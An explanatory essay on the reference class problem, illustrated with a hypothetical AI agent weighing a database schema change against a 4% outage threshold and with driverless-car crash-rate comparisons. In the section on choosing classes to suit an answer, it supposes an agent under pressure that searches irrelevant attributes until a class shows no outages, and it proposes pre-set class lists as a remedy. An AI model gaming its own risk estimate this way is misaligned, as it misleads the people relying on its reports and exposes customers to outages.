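# How an AI system should choose the reference class behind a risk estimate

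## What a reference class is and why the choice matters

A reference class is a population someone uses to estimate the probability of an event in a single case. The base rate is the observed frequency of the event in that population, and philosophers call the step from that frequency to a probability for one member *direct inference*. Every case belongs to many populations, and the event usually has a different frequency in each. Choosing among them is the reference class problem. An AI system faces this problem whenever it estimates a risk from past records, and the choice is hardest when the system acts under conditions those records do not cover.

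A puzzle from the philosophy of law gives a simple example of direct inference. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets and there are no witnesses. If we pick one man from the seats and nobody knows anything else about him, the probability that he did not pay is 0.501, because 501 of the 1,000 did not pay. More generally, if a share *r* of the members of class R have property T, and all we know about an individual is that they belong to R, the probability that they have T is *r*. Cohen objected to what a civil court would do with this number. If the court needs only the balance of probability, the organisers should win against this man and, by the same reasoning, against everyone else in the seats. They could then collect 1,000 admission fees, even though all sides agree that 499 people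 had already paid. The number itself is not in dispute, because the example has only one class to take it from.

Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, added more classes. In this version, 99% of the crowd failed to pay, but only 33% of the Canadians present and 10% of the former boy scouts present failed to pay. Alfred belongs to all three groups. The same form of inference, from a true premise each time, gives a 99%, 33% or 10% chance that he cheated, depending on the class used.

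Bolinger concludes that a frequency supports a matching degree of belief only if there is some reason to think its class is the relevant one. People can do without such a reason when they know of no other class, as in Cohen's rodeo example. In other cases, they often base it on what they know about causes. A doctor reading a biopsy considers the size and shape of a growth and ignores the day of the week it was found, a choice the doctor could not make from the percentages alone.

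### An agent with a job to do

An AI system can be in the same position. Suppose an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) works for a company that manages databases for many customers. Someone asks it to make a schema change (a change to a database's structure) on one customer's system. The target event, the outcome whose risk the agent must estimate, is an outage, which would cost 100 units. The agent can instead hand the job to an engineer, which would cost 4 units. If the probability of an outage is *p*, going ahead costs 100*p* on average, so the agent should go ahead only if *p* is below 4%.

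The company has kept a record of past changes:

| Class | Outages | Changes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Schema changes | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Schema changes, off-peak | 18 | 900 | 2% |
| Schema changes, peak hours | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| All changes on this customer's system | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Schema changes on this customer's system | 2 | 25 | 8% |

The job fits all of these descriptions, except that only one of the two about timing will apply, since the agent will make the change either off-peak or at peak hours. The agent goes ahead if it takes its figure from all changes, all changes on this customer's system, or all schema changes, but it calls the engineer if it takes the figure from schema changes on this customer's system. The counts are correct and the decision rule is the same in every case. A further complication is that the whole record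 comes from the old version of the database software, and the system now runs a new one.

### Venn's John Smith

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn described the difficulty of deciding which statistics to apply to a particular person, whom he called John Smith. Smith has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which puts him in another class, and Venn could find "no logical grounds of decision" between them. If 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do, then a Smith who belongs to all three classes has three different estimates of his chance of surviving the year. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later introduced the name "reference class". He held that anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first place it in a suitable class, and he advised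 using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

Venn thought the problem had a mild form and an aggravated one. It is mild when one class lies inside another, as schema changes lie inside the class of all changes. The narrower class resembles the case more closely, so Venn preferred it unless it had too few members to give a steady average. One then has to drop an attribute from the class's definition and accept a weaker resemblance to get more instances.

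The problem is harder when two classes both contain the case and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, so the two statistics point in opposite directions for an Englishman with tuberculosis. Most people would go by his disease, but, as Venn pointed out, they would be drawing on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains. "Schema changes" and "changes on this customer's system" compete in the same way.

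Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, formally define the problem in terms of competing classes alone. It arises when an individual *e* belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither inside the other, and Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂), where F is the event in question. Measuring the individual's own probability would solve the problem, but data yield frequencies only over sizeable groups, and a group required to match one person in every respect turns out to be empty. Machine learning does not avoid the problem, since by their account a trained model just forms the groups automatically.

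The natural response to two competing classes is to look at the cases that belong to both. Venn recommended this, saying that the insurer should draw up a separate table for consumptive English people. He guessed that in most practical cases their mortality would fall between the rates of the two larger groups.

That guess is unsafe. In the agent's record, 1.5% of changes on this customer's system and 3% of schema changes led to outages, but 8% of schema changes on this customer's system did. These figures are consistent. The customer's 400 changes include 25 schema changes and 6 outages, and those schema changes could account for anywhere from none to all of the outages. The rates for the two broader classes are therefore compatible with any rate from 0% to 24% where they overlap. A combination of features can carry a risk that neither feature carries alone. Perhaps most systems handle schema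 changes easily, and this customer's system handles most other changes easily, but its tables are so large that restructuring one blocks everything else. An agent that treated 1.5% and 3% as the limits of the risk would go ahead without considering this possibility.

### Would another theory of probability help?

All of this treats probabilities as frequencies, a view called frequentism. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the main rival interpretations of probability also face the reference class problem, though philosophers have often considered it fatal to frequentism in particular.

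The classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. Someone has to decide which cases are equally possible, and the probability can depend heavily on that choice. Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are treated as equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are.

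On the logical interpretation, which Rudolf Carnap did most to develop, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The probability of an outage may therefore differ depending on whether the evidence is "this is a schema change" or "this is a change on this customer's system." Carnap said to use all the evidence one has. This gives a single answer only after someone has also picked a language for describing the evidence and one of the many inductive rules his system allows.

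Karl Popper's propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a result. But the agent's job is an instance of many set-ups, such as "a schema change" and "a schema change on this system at this hour", and their tendencies may differ.

Subjectivism treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist who requires only that beliefs obey the rules of probability has no reference class problem, because any probability is acceptable if it is consistent with the person's others. But a subjectivist who also wants beliefs to match observed frequencies has to choose which frequencies to use, and so faces the reference class problem again.

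Hájek accepts that some versions of these interpretations avoid the reference class problem. He calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's actions. That objection seems right, at least for risk estimates, because an estimate isn't worth acting on if the agent was free to choose either 1% or 8%.

Hájek's own proposal first divides the problem in two. The first part is the metaphysical question of what the probability of an event *is* if it changes with the description. Hájek answers that the question is incomplete. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek takes conditional probability as basic, so a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Just as a town can lie north of one city and south of another, Alfred can have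 one probability of having cheated given that he is in the crowd and another given that he is a former scout, and the two figures don't conflict.

The second part is the epistemological question of which of these conditional probabilities a person should go by. Hájek concedes that his proposal leaves this open, and it is most of the difficulty for someone who must produce a number. The agent can write P(outage | schema change) = 3%, P(outage | this customer's system) = 1.5% and P(outage | both) = 8%. Each correctly summarizes the record, but the agent still does not know which to compare with its 4% threshold. It also cannot condition on everything it knows, because it knows that the system runs the new version of the software, and the company has no record of any change made under that version.

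In a similar argument in medicine, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, about individual cases. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the real issue is which objective considerations should bear on the judgment. A doctor who calls the number a credence still has to choose which patients' outcomes to base it on.

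### Thin data and shift

Even after the agent has settled on a class, the base rate may mislead it, and it can do so for two unrelated reasons.

One problem is thin data, which means too few cases or events to estimate a rate precisely. The 8% for schema changes on this customer's system rests on two outages in 25 attempts. With one fewer outage, it would have been 4%, exactly at the threshold. Even if these changes carried the same 3% risk as schema changes in general, two or more outages would occur in about 17% of sets of 25 attempts (1 − 0.97²⁵ − 25 × 0.03 × 0.97²⁴), so the high figure may be bad luck. More cases of the same kind would solve this, and an agent that cannot wait for them can supplement its data with cases from a larger class.

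The other problem is shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions in which someone uses the estimate. The 1% rate for all changes is based on 20,000 cases, so the data aren't thin, but they all come from the old software. Another 20,000 cases from the same source would make the estimate of the old rate more precise but wouldn't help the agent estimate the new one. The agent can reduce the error from shift by correcting the old figures for whatever has changed, giving them less weight, or collecting new ones.

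Statisticians distinguish kinds of shift by what varies and what stays fixed. Here, *x* stands for the features of a change and *y* for whether an outage follows.

- In covariate shift the mix of cases, P(*x*), changes while the risk of each kind of case, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. If more schema changes now happen at peak hours, their overall rate climbs above 3%, although the rates of 2% off-peak and 12% at peak still hold.
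- In label shift the overall rate of the event, P(*y*), changes while the features typical of cases with and without it, P(*x* | *y*), stay the same. Outages after schema changes might double, with 40% of them still at peak hours (12 of the 30 on record) and with peak hours still making up about 9% of the changes that went well.
- In concept shift the risk of the same kind of case, P(*y* | *x*), changes. An off-peak schema change that led to an outage 2% of the time on the old version might do so 5% of the time on the new one.

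Venn had already seen that a change in a group's makeup can make an accurate statistic wrong. He observed that an insurer could charge a consumptive Englishman bound for Madeira either the English rate or the consumptive rate and still cover its claims in the long run, because both averages are accurate. This works only while the proportion of consumptives among the English customers stays the same. Once the consumptives notice that they pay less at the consumptive rate, they leave the English class. The death rate of that class then rises because it has lost its lowest-risk members, even though nobody's health has changed.

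The new database version could bring one or more of these kinds of shift, and nobody can tell which from the old record alone. A larger class wouldn't solve this problem. The agent could get more data by switching from the customer's 25 schema changes to the company's 20,000 changes of every sort, but it would still be relying on data from software that the customer no longer runs.

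## Defining the event, the exposure and the candidate populations

Before the agent can choose between 1% and 8%, it has to know what each figure counts. Two records can both have a column headed "outages" and follow different rules for filling it in. The first part of the job is mostly bookkeeping:

1. Define the target event, including how severe it must be and how long after the action it still counts.
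2. Choose the exposure, which is the unit for counting opportunities for the event, such as miles, policy-years or changes made.
3. List the populations that contain the case, preferably before looking at their rates.
4. For each population, write down who gathered the record, what they left out and what they counted as an event.

In the invented database example, suppose the company logs an outage whenever a database stops answering for five minutes or more within a day of a change. The agent should check that the 100-unit loss applies to outages of this kind. It should also check for outages the log misses, such as one that occurs a week after a change damages an index. If engineers abandoned the changes that looked dangerous, the rates cover only the changes they finished, and an agent that finishes every change will cause outages more often.

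### Reference class forecasting

Planners already use a procedure like this. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to start from a reference class and its spread of outcomes. An editor guessing how many copies a new book will sell would first find out how books of that kind usually sell, then move the guess toward their average. The less reliable such guesses are, the further the editor should move this one.

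Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the idea into reference class forecasting, a method for setting project budgets. The planner collects comparable finished projects, works out how far each went over budget, and adds enough to the new budget to bring the chance of an overrun down to an acceptable level. In an early use in 2004, consultants applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including a 25% allowance on a base of about £255 million. The consultants compared it with past rail projects, half of which had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. On those figures, the line needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. The city later built parts of two planned lines together, so the final cost isn't a direct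 test of the forecast.

The result depends on the definition of an overrun. Flyvbjerg measured overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build, with inflation removed. Measuring from a later budget would usually make overruns look smaller, because planners have often raised it by then.

### Choosing the denominator

Changing the unit of exposure can reverse a comparison even when the counts stay the same. The customer in the example had 6 outages in 400 changes, or 1.5%, against 1% for the whole company, so its system looks riskier than average. If the company has 25 customers, its 200 outages average 8 per customer, and this customer, with 6, looks safer than average. This happens because the customer makes only 400 changes, while the average customer makes 800. Outages per customer would help a manager decide how much support each customer needs. The agent needs outages per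 change, because it is about to make one change and its 4% threshold applies to a single change.

A road crash rate depends on whether the analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, which runs a ride-hailing service with driverless cars, gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous if the analyst counts crashes for the humans and crashed vehicles for the driverless fleet.

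National crash figures are easy to misuse by comparing rates that have different units. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would seem 32% worse than human drivers when compared with the crash rate, but 24% better when compared with the vehicle rate, which has the same unit as the fleet's figure.

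*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, advises analysts to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Miles per crash can make different improvements look the same. An increase from 750,000 to 1,000,000 miles per crash adds as many miles as an increase from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first removes a quarter of the crashes and the second removes half.

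Two crash rates can both be measured per mile and still reflect different exposure. A mile driven by an empty robotaxi puts fewer people at risk than a mile driven by a person. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their driverless sample had nobody inside when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage split by occupancy. Waymo replies that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is 82% below the human rate, the same reduction as for injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

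### Driverless cars: what counts as a crash

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is a useful test of these steps, because several groups have used overlapping data and made different choices.

Choosing a target event involves a trade-off, because the worst outcomes matter most but provide the least data. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, from about 58 expected crashes to 3. A 95% Poisson interval around those 3 crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

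Teoh and colleagues studied an earlier, smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and compared it with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. They counted every crash serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

The researchers had to filter the crash reports to get to 1.28. During those years, federal rules made operators of driverless cars report almost any contact, even if it was slight. Human drivers in California and Texas have to report only crashes that cause at least $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report many of those. The researchers removed duplicates from the 1,692 federal records for all operators, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped events on private property, events with a human driving and events that weren't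 really crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

That judgment determines the result. Dividing their counts of driverless Waymo crashes by the mileage gives three very different comparisons with the same human rate:

| Waymo crashes included | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
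|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed the first screening | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison, because it sets scratched bumpers against police reports, but anyone who downloads both files and divides will get the same result.

The coding is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues checked it against signs of police involvement in the files. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, and the researchers concluded that their method was, if anything, unfavorable to the driverless cars. The percentages don't quite support that, because they imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted as possibly reportable. However, police may get involved after a minor driverless-car crash that two human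 drivers would have settled between themselves. Scaling up Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would only lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%.

The alternative is to leave the driverless count alone and raise the human count to include crashes that never reach the police. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2023), uses two published estimates of how many there are. One, based on telephone surveys and insurance records, is that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, which means multiplying the police count by 2.5. The other, from a study that recorded ordinary people's driving, is 84%, which means multiplying it by 6.25. An analyst can therefore make the human rate of minor crashes 2.5 times as high by switching from one respectable source to the other.

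The comparison for injury crashes is less sensitive to underreporting. Waymo assumes that 32% of these crashes go unreported, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to roughly 2.56, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo compares airbag deployments with the uncorrected police count, so the large difference there doesn't depend on an estimate of underreporting.

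The event can also be defined as an insurance claim. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over about 25 million miles. By Waymo's account, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A liability claim depends partly on who was responsible, whereas the crash studies include crashes in which someone else hits the car from behind. The distinction matters because Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The interval for the second figure includes no difference.

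### Driverless cars: which human drivers

The comparison also needs a population of human drivers, and all US drivers is a poor choice because crash rates vary widely between cities. Autonomous Vehicle International reports from Waymo's research on 50 urban areas that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A comparison with the national average would make a fleet look too safe in Boston and too dangerous in Memphis.

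Waymo therefore starts with the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, which its benchmark doesn't cover. It then applies a method by Chen and colleagues that gives each part of a county the same weight in the human crash rate as it has in Waymo's mileage, because a ride-hailing service spends much of its time in dense districts, where people crash more. The human rates for injury crashes then run from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If an analyst compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with the Phoenix rate, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 90% to 66%.

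The benchmark also changes as the service changes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023 and reported a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. The present figure is 3.77. It could have risen without human drivers getting worse, because Waymo has since added cities and begun weighting by district.

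Matching the time of day is harder. Waymo (2026) found that human drivers' risk of a fatal crash rises sharply late at night and at weekends. It has built time-matched benchmarks for four of its areas, but its main figures aren't adjusted for time because the public mileage data are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison than it should. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But nobody can convert those shares into risks without knowing how many miles each group drove in the dark.

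These choices can greatly change the estimate, as studies of Waymo in San Francisco show. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there than human drivers, and their injury figures (0.31 per million miles for Waymo against 1.27 for humans) give a reduction of 76%. Waymo, using later data, reports 90%. The two studies differ most on the human injury rate, which is 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.6. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the county and gave most weight to the districts where its cars drive.

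One way to deal with such a spread is to try the least favourable pairing. Comparing Waymo's higher rate of 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.27 still gives a 47% reduction, so the estimates agree that there is a benefit in San Francisco, though its size is quite uncertain. In Austin, the institute's study found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human one, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too few to support a conclusion.

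Besides place and time, the reference class must specify the type of driver. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on the institute's study, objected that the ordinary human driver is far too low a standard. The average does include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Crash rates can be measured for some stricter groups. When the Swiss Re researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, the reductions fell from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury. Professional drivers are another candidate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hailing trips in San Francisco as its standard. Waymo's crash rate in its first million or so driverless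 miles was below that standard, and the rate of a rival company, Cruise, was well above it.

"Driverless cars" is also a reference class, and a bad one for predicting a particular company's record. It is hard to improve because Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, the one operator that publishes enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. But the mix doesn't show how often any of them crash, and a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash far too often.

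### Choosing classes to suit an answer

Because many reference classes are defensible, someone who wants a particular answer can often find one that gives it. The industry, its critics and its regulators all measure driverless cars against different standards, according to *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes commentary on Waymo's safety claims.

An agent under pressure to finish its work could always get below the 4% threshold with little effort, by trying irrelevant attributes until one yields a class with no outages. In the agent's record, two of the 25 schema changes on this customer's system caused outages. Suppose 12 of the 25 changes share an irrelevant attribute with the present job, such as an even ticket number, and 13 do not. The chance that both outages fall among the 13 is 13/25 × 12/24, or 26%. If the agent tries 20 such attributes, it can expect about five of them to yield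 a class with no outages.

The usual remedy is to fix the list of classes before seeing the rates. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and planned analyses first, and runs each comparison once it has driven enough miles to detect a difference. This helps, though the company still chooses the standard for its own product and sometimes revises its methods (it publishes notes on the changes). The institute's study is stronger evidence that the choice of benchmark didn't create the result, because outsiders made different choices and still found a large reduction, although they had to take the mileage from Waymo.

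The agent also can't choose classes blind, because its table already shows the rates. The company could instead ask engineers who haven't seen the outage counts which attributes ought to matter for each type of job. They would have to give a reason for each attribute, as Bolinger requires. "Schema change" would pass easily, since restructuring a database table can block everything that uses it, but an even ticket number would not.

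A list made in advance can still be wrong. The engineers may forget to consider table size, and the agent may notice that this customer's tables are enormous. Forbidding the agent to add a class would waste that knowledge. It is better to allow the addition but require the agent to record its reason and report the estimate both with and without the new class.

The list should also include classes that have no data, such as schema changes made under the new version of the software. If the list omits that class because it has no rate, the 25 schema changes on the customer's old software will look like the closest match.

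## Rules for choosing between broad and narrow classes

Once the agent has listed its classes, it needs a rule for choosing among their rates. The best-known rule is Reichenbach's, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. When two classes overlap, he advised using the members they have in common (quoted in Williamson 2022, *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*).

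In the database example, the answer depends on whether 25 changes make a reliable record. If they do, the agent takes 8% from the schema changes on this customer's system and calls the engineer. If they don't, it has to choose between two broader classes, all schema changes (3%) and all changes on this customer's system (1.5%). Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such a case. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach advised gathering data on the overlap between the two classes before drawing any conclusion. In this case, the data on the overlap are the same 25 changes that the agent has already rejected as unreliable.

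Reichenbach's demand for reliability also rules out the narrowest class of all, which contains only the present job. Its outage rate is either 0% or 100%, and the agent can't know which until it has made the change. Thorn points out in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that any theory has to explain why a useless fact about a narrow class doesn't cancel a useful one about a broad class. Reichenbach's wording doesn't help the agent decide whether to use a class of 25, however.

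The American philosopher Wesley Salmon instead recommended the broadest *homogeneous* class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant attribute divides it into parts with different rates. Schema changes are not homogeneous, because 2% of those made off-peak led to outages, compared with 12% of those made at peak hours. Salmon's rule is attractive because an agent following it knows when to stop dividing. Splitting a homogeneous class further would discard data and gain nothing.

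A finite record can't show that a class is homogeneous, though it can show that it isn't. The attribute that matters may be one that nobody wrote down, such as the size of the tables. The effect of a recorded attribute can also go unnoticed. If schema changes on this customer's system carried a 6% risk, twice the general rate, 25 attempts would still produce at most one outage 55% of the time, and the record would look normal. More data would reveal that difference, but a smaller one could still be missed. Salmon also identified reference classes with infinite sequences of events, and any finite stretch of events is compatible with any long-run rate. Somebody also has to decide which attributes count as relevant. If "was followed by an outage" counts, no class with mixed outcomes is homogeneous, because that attribute splits it into parts with rates of 0% and 100%.

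### Why a narrower class should be more accurate

Philosophers since Venn have mostly treated the preference for narrower classes as obvious. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn offers a proof that this preference makes estimates more accurate.

The proof measures accuracy with a scoring rule, which scores a stated probability according to whether the event happened. S(*r*, 1) is the score for stating *r* if the event happens, and S(*r*, 0) is the score if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *s* but states *r* expects to score *s*·S(*r*, 1) + (1 − *s*)·S(*r*, 0). A scoring rule is *proper* if no *r* gives a higher expected score than *r* = *s*, so nobody can expect to gain by stating a probability they don't believe. The most familiar example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,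 where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A population can be divided into the smallest groups that the forecaster can tell apart. Thorn considers only policies that give every member of such a group the same probability, since the forecaster has no grounds for treating them differently. If a group has *n* members, a share *f* of whom experience the event, and the forecaster states *r* for all of them, their scores add up to *n*[*f*·S(*r*, 1) + (1 − *f*)·S(*r*, 0)]. Apart from the factor *n*, this is the expected score of someone who believes *f* and states *r*, so under a proper rule no value of *r* scores better than *f*. The same holds in every group, so a forecaster who always uses the rate of the narrowest distinguishable group does at least as well as one who follows any other policy of this kind.

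If an agent states a risk of *r* for a group in which the event occurs with frequency *f*, its average Brier penalty is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*r* − *f*)². Stating 3% for all 1,000 past schema changes would have given an average penalty of 0.0291, while stating 2% off-peak and 12% at peak hours would have given 0.0282. The difference is only 0.0009, but the finer figures would have led the agent to hand over the 100 peak-hour changes, losing 400 units, instead of causing 12 outages and losing 1,200.

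The proof doesn't hold for every measure of accuracy. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the best policy for any event with a rate below 50% would be to forecast zero. That seems a better reason to reject the measure than the proof. The proof also assumes that the forecaster judges every member of the group. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, objects that someone may care only about getting one case right. The philosopher John Pollock's answer to this worry was that all cases are single cases, and that people who reason this way will tend to get them right. His answer suits an agent that makes thousands of changes.

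A more serious limitation is that the forecaster must know each group's exact rate. The agent knows only that 2 of 25 changes went wrong. If *f* is the true rate for schema changes on this customer's system, an estimate from 25 cases has an expected squared error of *f*(1 − *f*)/25, while the general 3% has a squared error of (*f* − 0.03)². The small sample gives the lower expected error only if *f* is below about 1% or above about 8.6%. Between those values, the broader class does, even though it describes the job less well. Wallmann calls this the conflict of narrowness and precision.

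### Kyburg and Teng's criteria

In 2001 the philosopher Henry Kyburg and the computer scientist Choh Man Teng proposed rules that give each class an interval of possible rates. Two intervals conflict if neither lies wholly inside the other. In Wallmann's statement, the rules are as follows:

- *Specificity.* If a class and a narrower class inside it have conflicting intervals, use the narrower class. Given 40–60% for the broad class and 50–80% for the narrow one, the answer is 50–80%.
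- *Precision.* If their intervals don't conflict, use the tighter interval. Given 30–50% for the broad class and 25–70% for the narrow one, the answer is 30–50%.
- *Combination.* If neither class contains the other, use the shortest interval that covers both. Given 30–50% and 40–70%, the answer is 30–70%.

The system applies the specificity rule first, working outward from the narrowest class. It then applies the precision rule, followed by the combination rule. Together these rule out the class that contains only the present job, because its interval runs from 0% to 100%, which can't conflict with any other interval and is always less precise.

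For the agent, 95% confidence intervals can supply the ranges:

| Class | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schema changes on this customer's system | 8% | 1.0–26% |
| Schema changes | 3% | 2.0–4.3% |
| All changes on this customer's system | 1.5% | 0.6–3.2% |
| All changes | 1% | 0.9–1.1% |

The narrowest class has an interval of 1.0–26%. It conflicts with two broader classes, all changes and all changes on this customer's system, because both of their intervals start below 1.0% and end below 26%. The specificity rule removes those two. The interval for schema changes lies inside 1.0–26%, so it doesn't conflict, and the agent uses it because it is tighter. The agent therefore discards the customer's own record and puts the risk at roughly 2% to 4.3%, so it still can't tell whether the risk is below its threshold.

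One more outage would change this result. With 3 outages in 25 changes, the customer's interval would run from about 2.5% to 31% and no longer contain the interval for schema changes, so specificity would apply. The answer would then go from about 2–4% to 2.5–31%.

Wallmann makes the same objection with simpler numbers. Suppose a narrow class has a rate between 0.20 and 0.60. If the broad class has a rate of 0.20, the precision rule gives 0.20. If the broad rate is 0.19, the intervals conflict and the answer becomes the whole range from 0.20 to 0.60, but a difference of one percentage point should not change the estimate that much.

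Wallmann also objects that the rules treat every value in an interval alike, although a sample makes values near the middle more credible than values at the edge. An outcome of 2 in 25 is about twice as likely at a true rate of 8% as at 3%. This is weak evidence of a higher risk, but the criterion of precision gives it no weight.

M. Stone's 1987 example shows how this can lead to a bad bet. Of the balls the Ace Urn Company orders for its urns, 51% are red and the rest are black. For its Taiwan division, we know only that the share of red balls is between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan and offers a meal to anyone who guesses its colour. Because 51% lies inside the wider interval, the precision rule gives 51%, and we should guess red. Yet nearly all the possible shares for Taiwan are below 50%, and Stone and Wallmann would both guess black.

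In a variant of this case in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, 51% of the balls in all the company's urns are red. We examine one urn of 100 balls under lighting that reveals only which balls are white, and count 49 white ones. Kyburg's rule still gives a 51% chance that a ball from this urn is red, which is right only if the other 51 are all red. Thorn concludes that a broad rate no longer justifies an estimate once we know more about the narrower class than we would about an arbitrary subset of the same size. By that standard, the agent can't ignore its customer's 2 outages in 25.

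### An early program

*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013), first presented in 1986, describes the first implementation of Kyburg's rules, a program from the University of Rochester. The program starts with the class with the tightest interval and compares it with every class whose interval conflicts with that one. If the first class is narrower than all of these, the program reports its interval. Otherwise it tries the class with the next tightest interval. Loui's example is the chance that the New York Mets win a home game with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. If the program has records for home games and for Gooden's home games, but nothing about Hernandez, it leaves Hernandez out.

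Most of the computation went into finding the classes that contained the case and proving which were subsets of others, rather than into arithmetic. Loui found that in practice it was enough to use a much simpler language, in which every class is an intersection of named attributes. He thought the method suited diagnosis, where avoiding errors matters more than speed, because a fact stored anywhere in the system might bear on the answer. An agent today has faster hardware, but the number of classes still grows quickly with the number of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes of a database change define more than a million classes that contain it, and most will have no members on record.

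### When neither class contains the other

Suppose the agent knows that it will make its change off-peak. The interval for off-peak schema changes is 1.2% to 3.1%, which conflicts with the interval for all schema changes and replaces it because the off-peak class is more specific. But off-peak schema changes and schema changes on this customer's system are competing classes. Under the combination rule as Wallmann states it, the agent has to cover both intervals, so its answer becomes 1.0% to 26%, which is far vaguer than its estimate without the reassuring fact that the change is off-peak.

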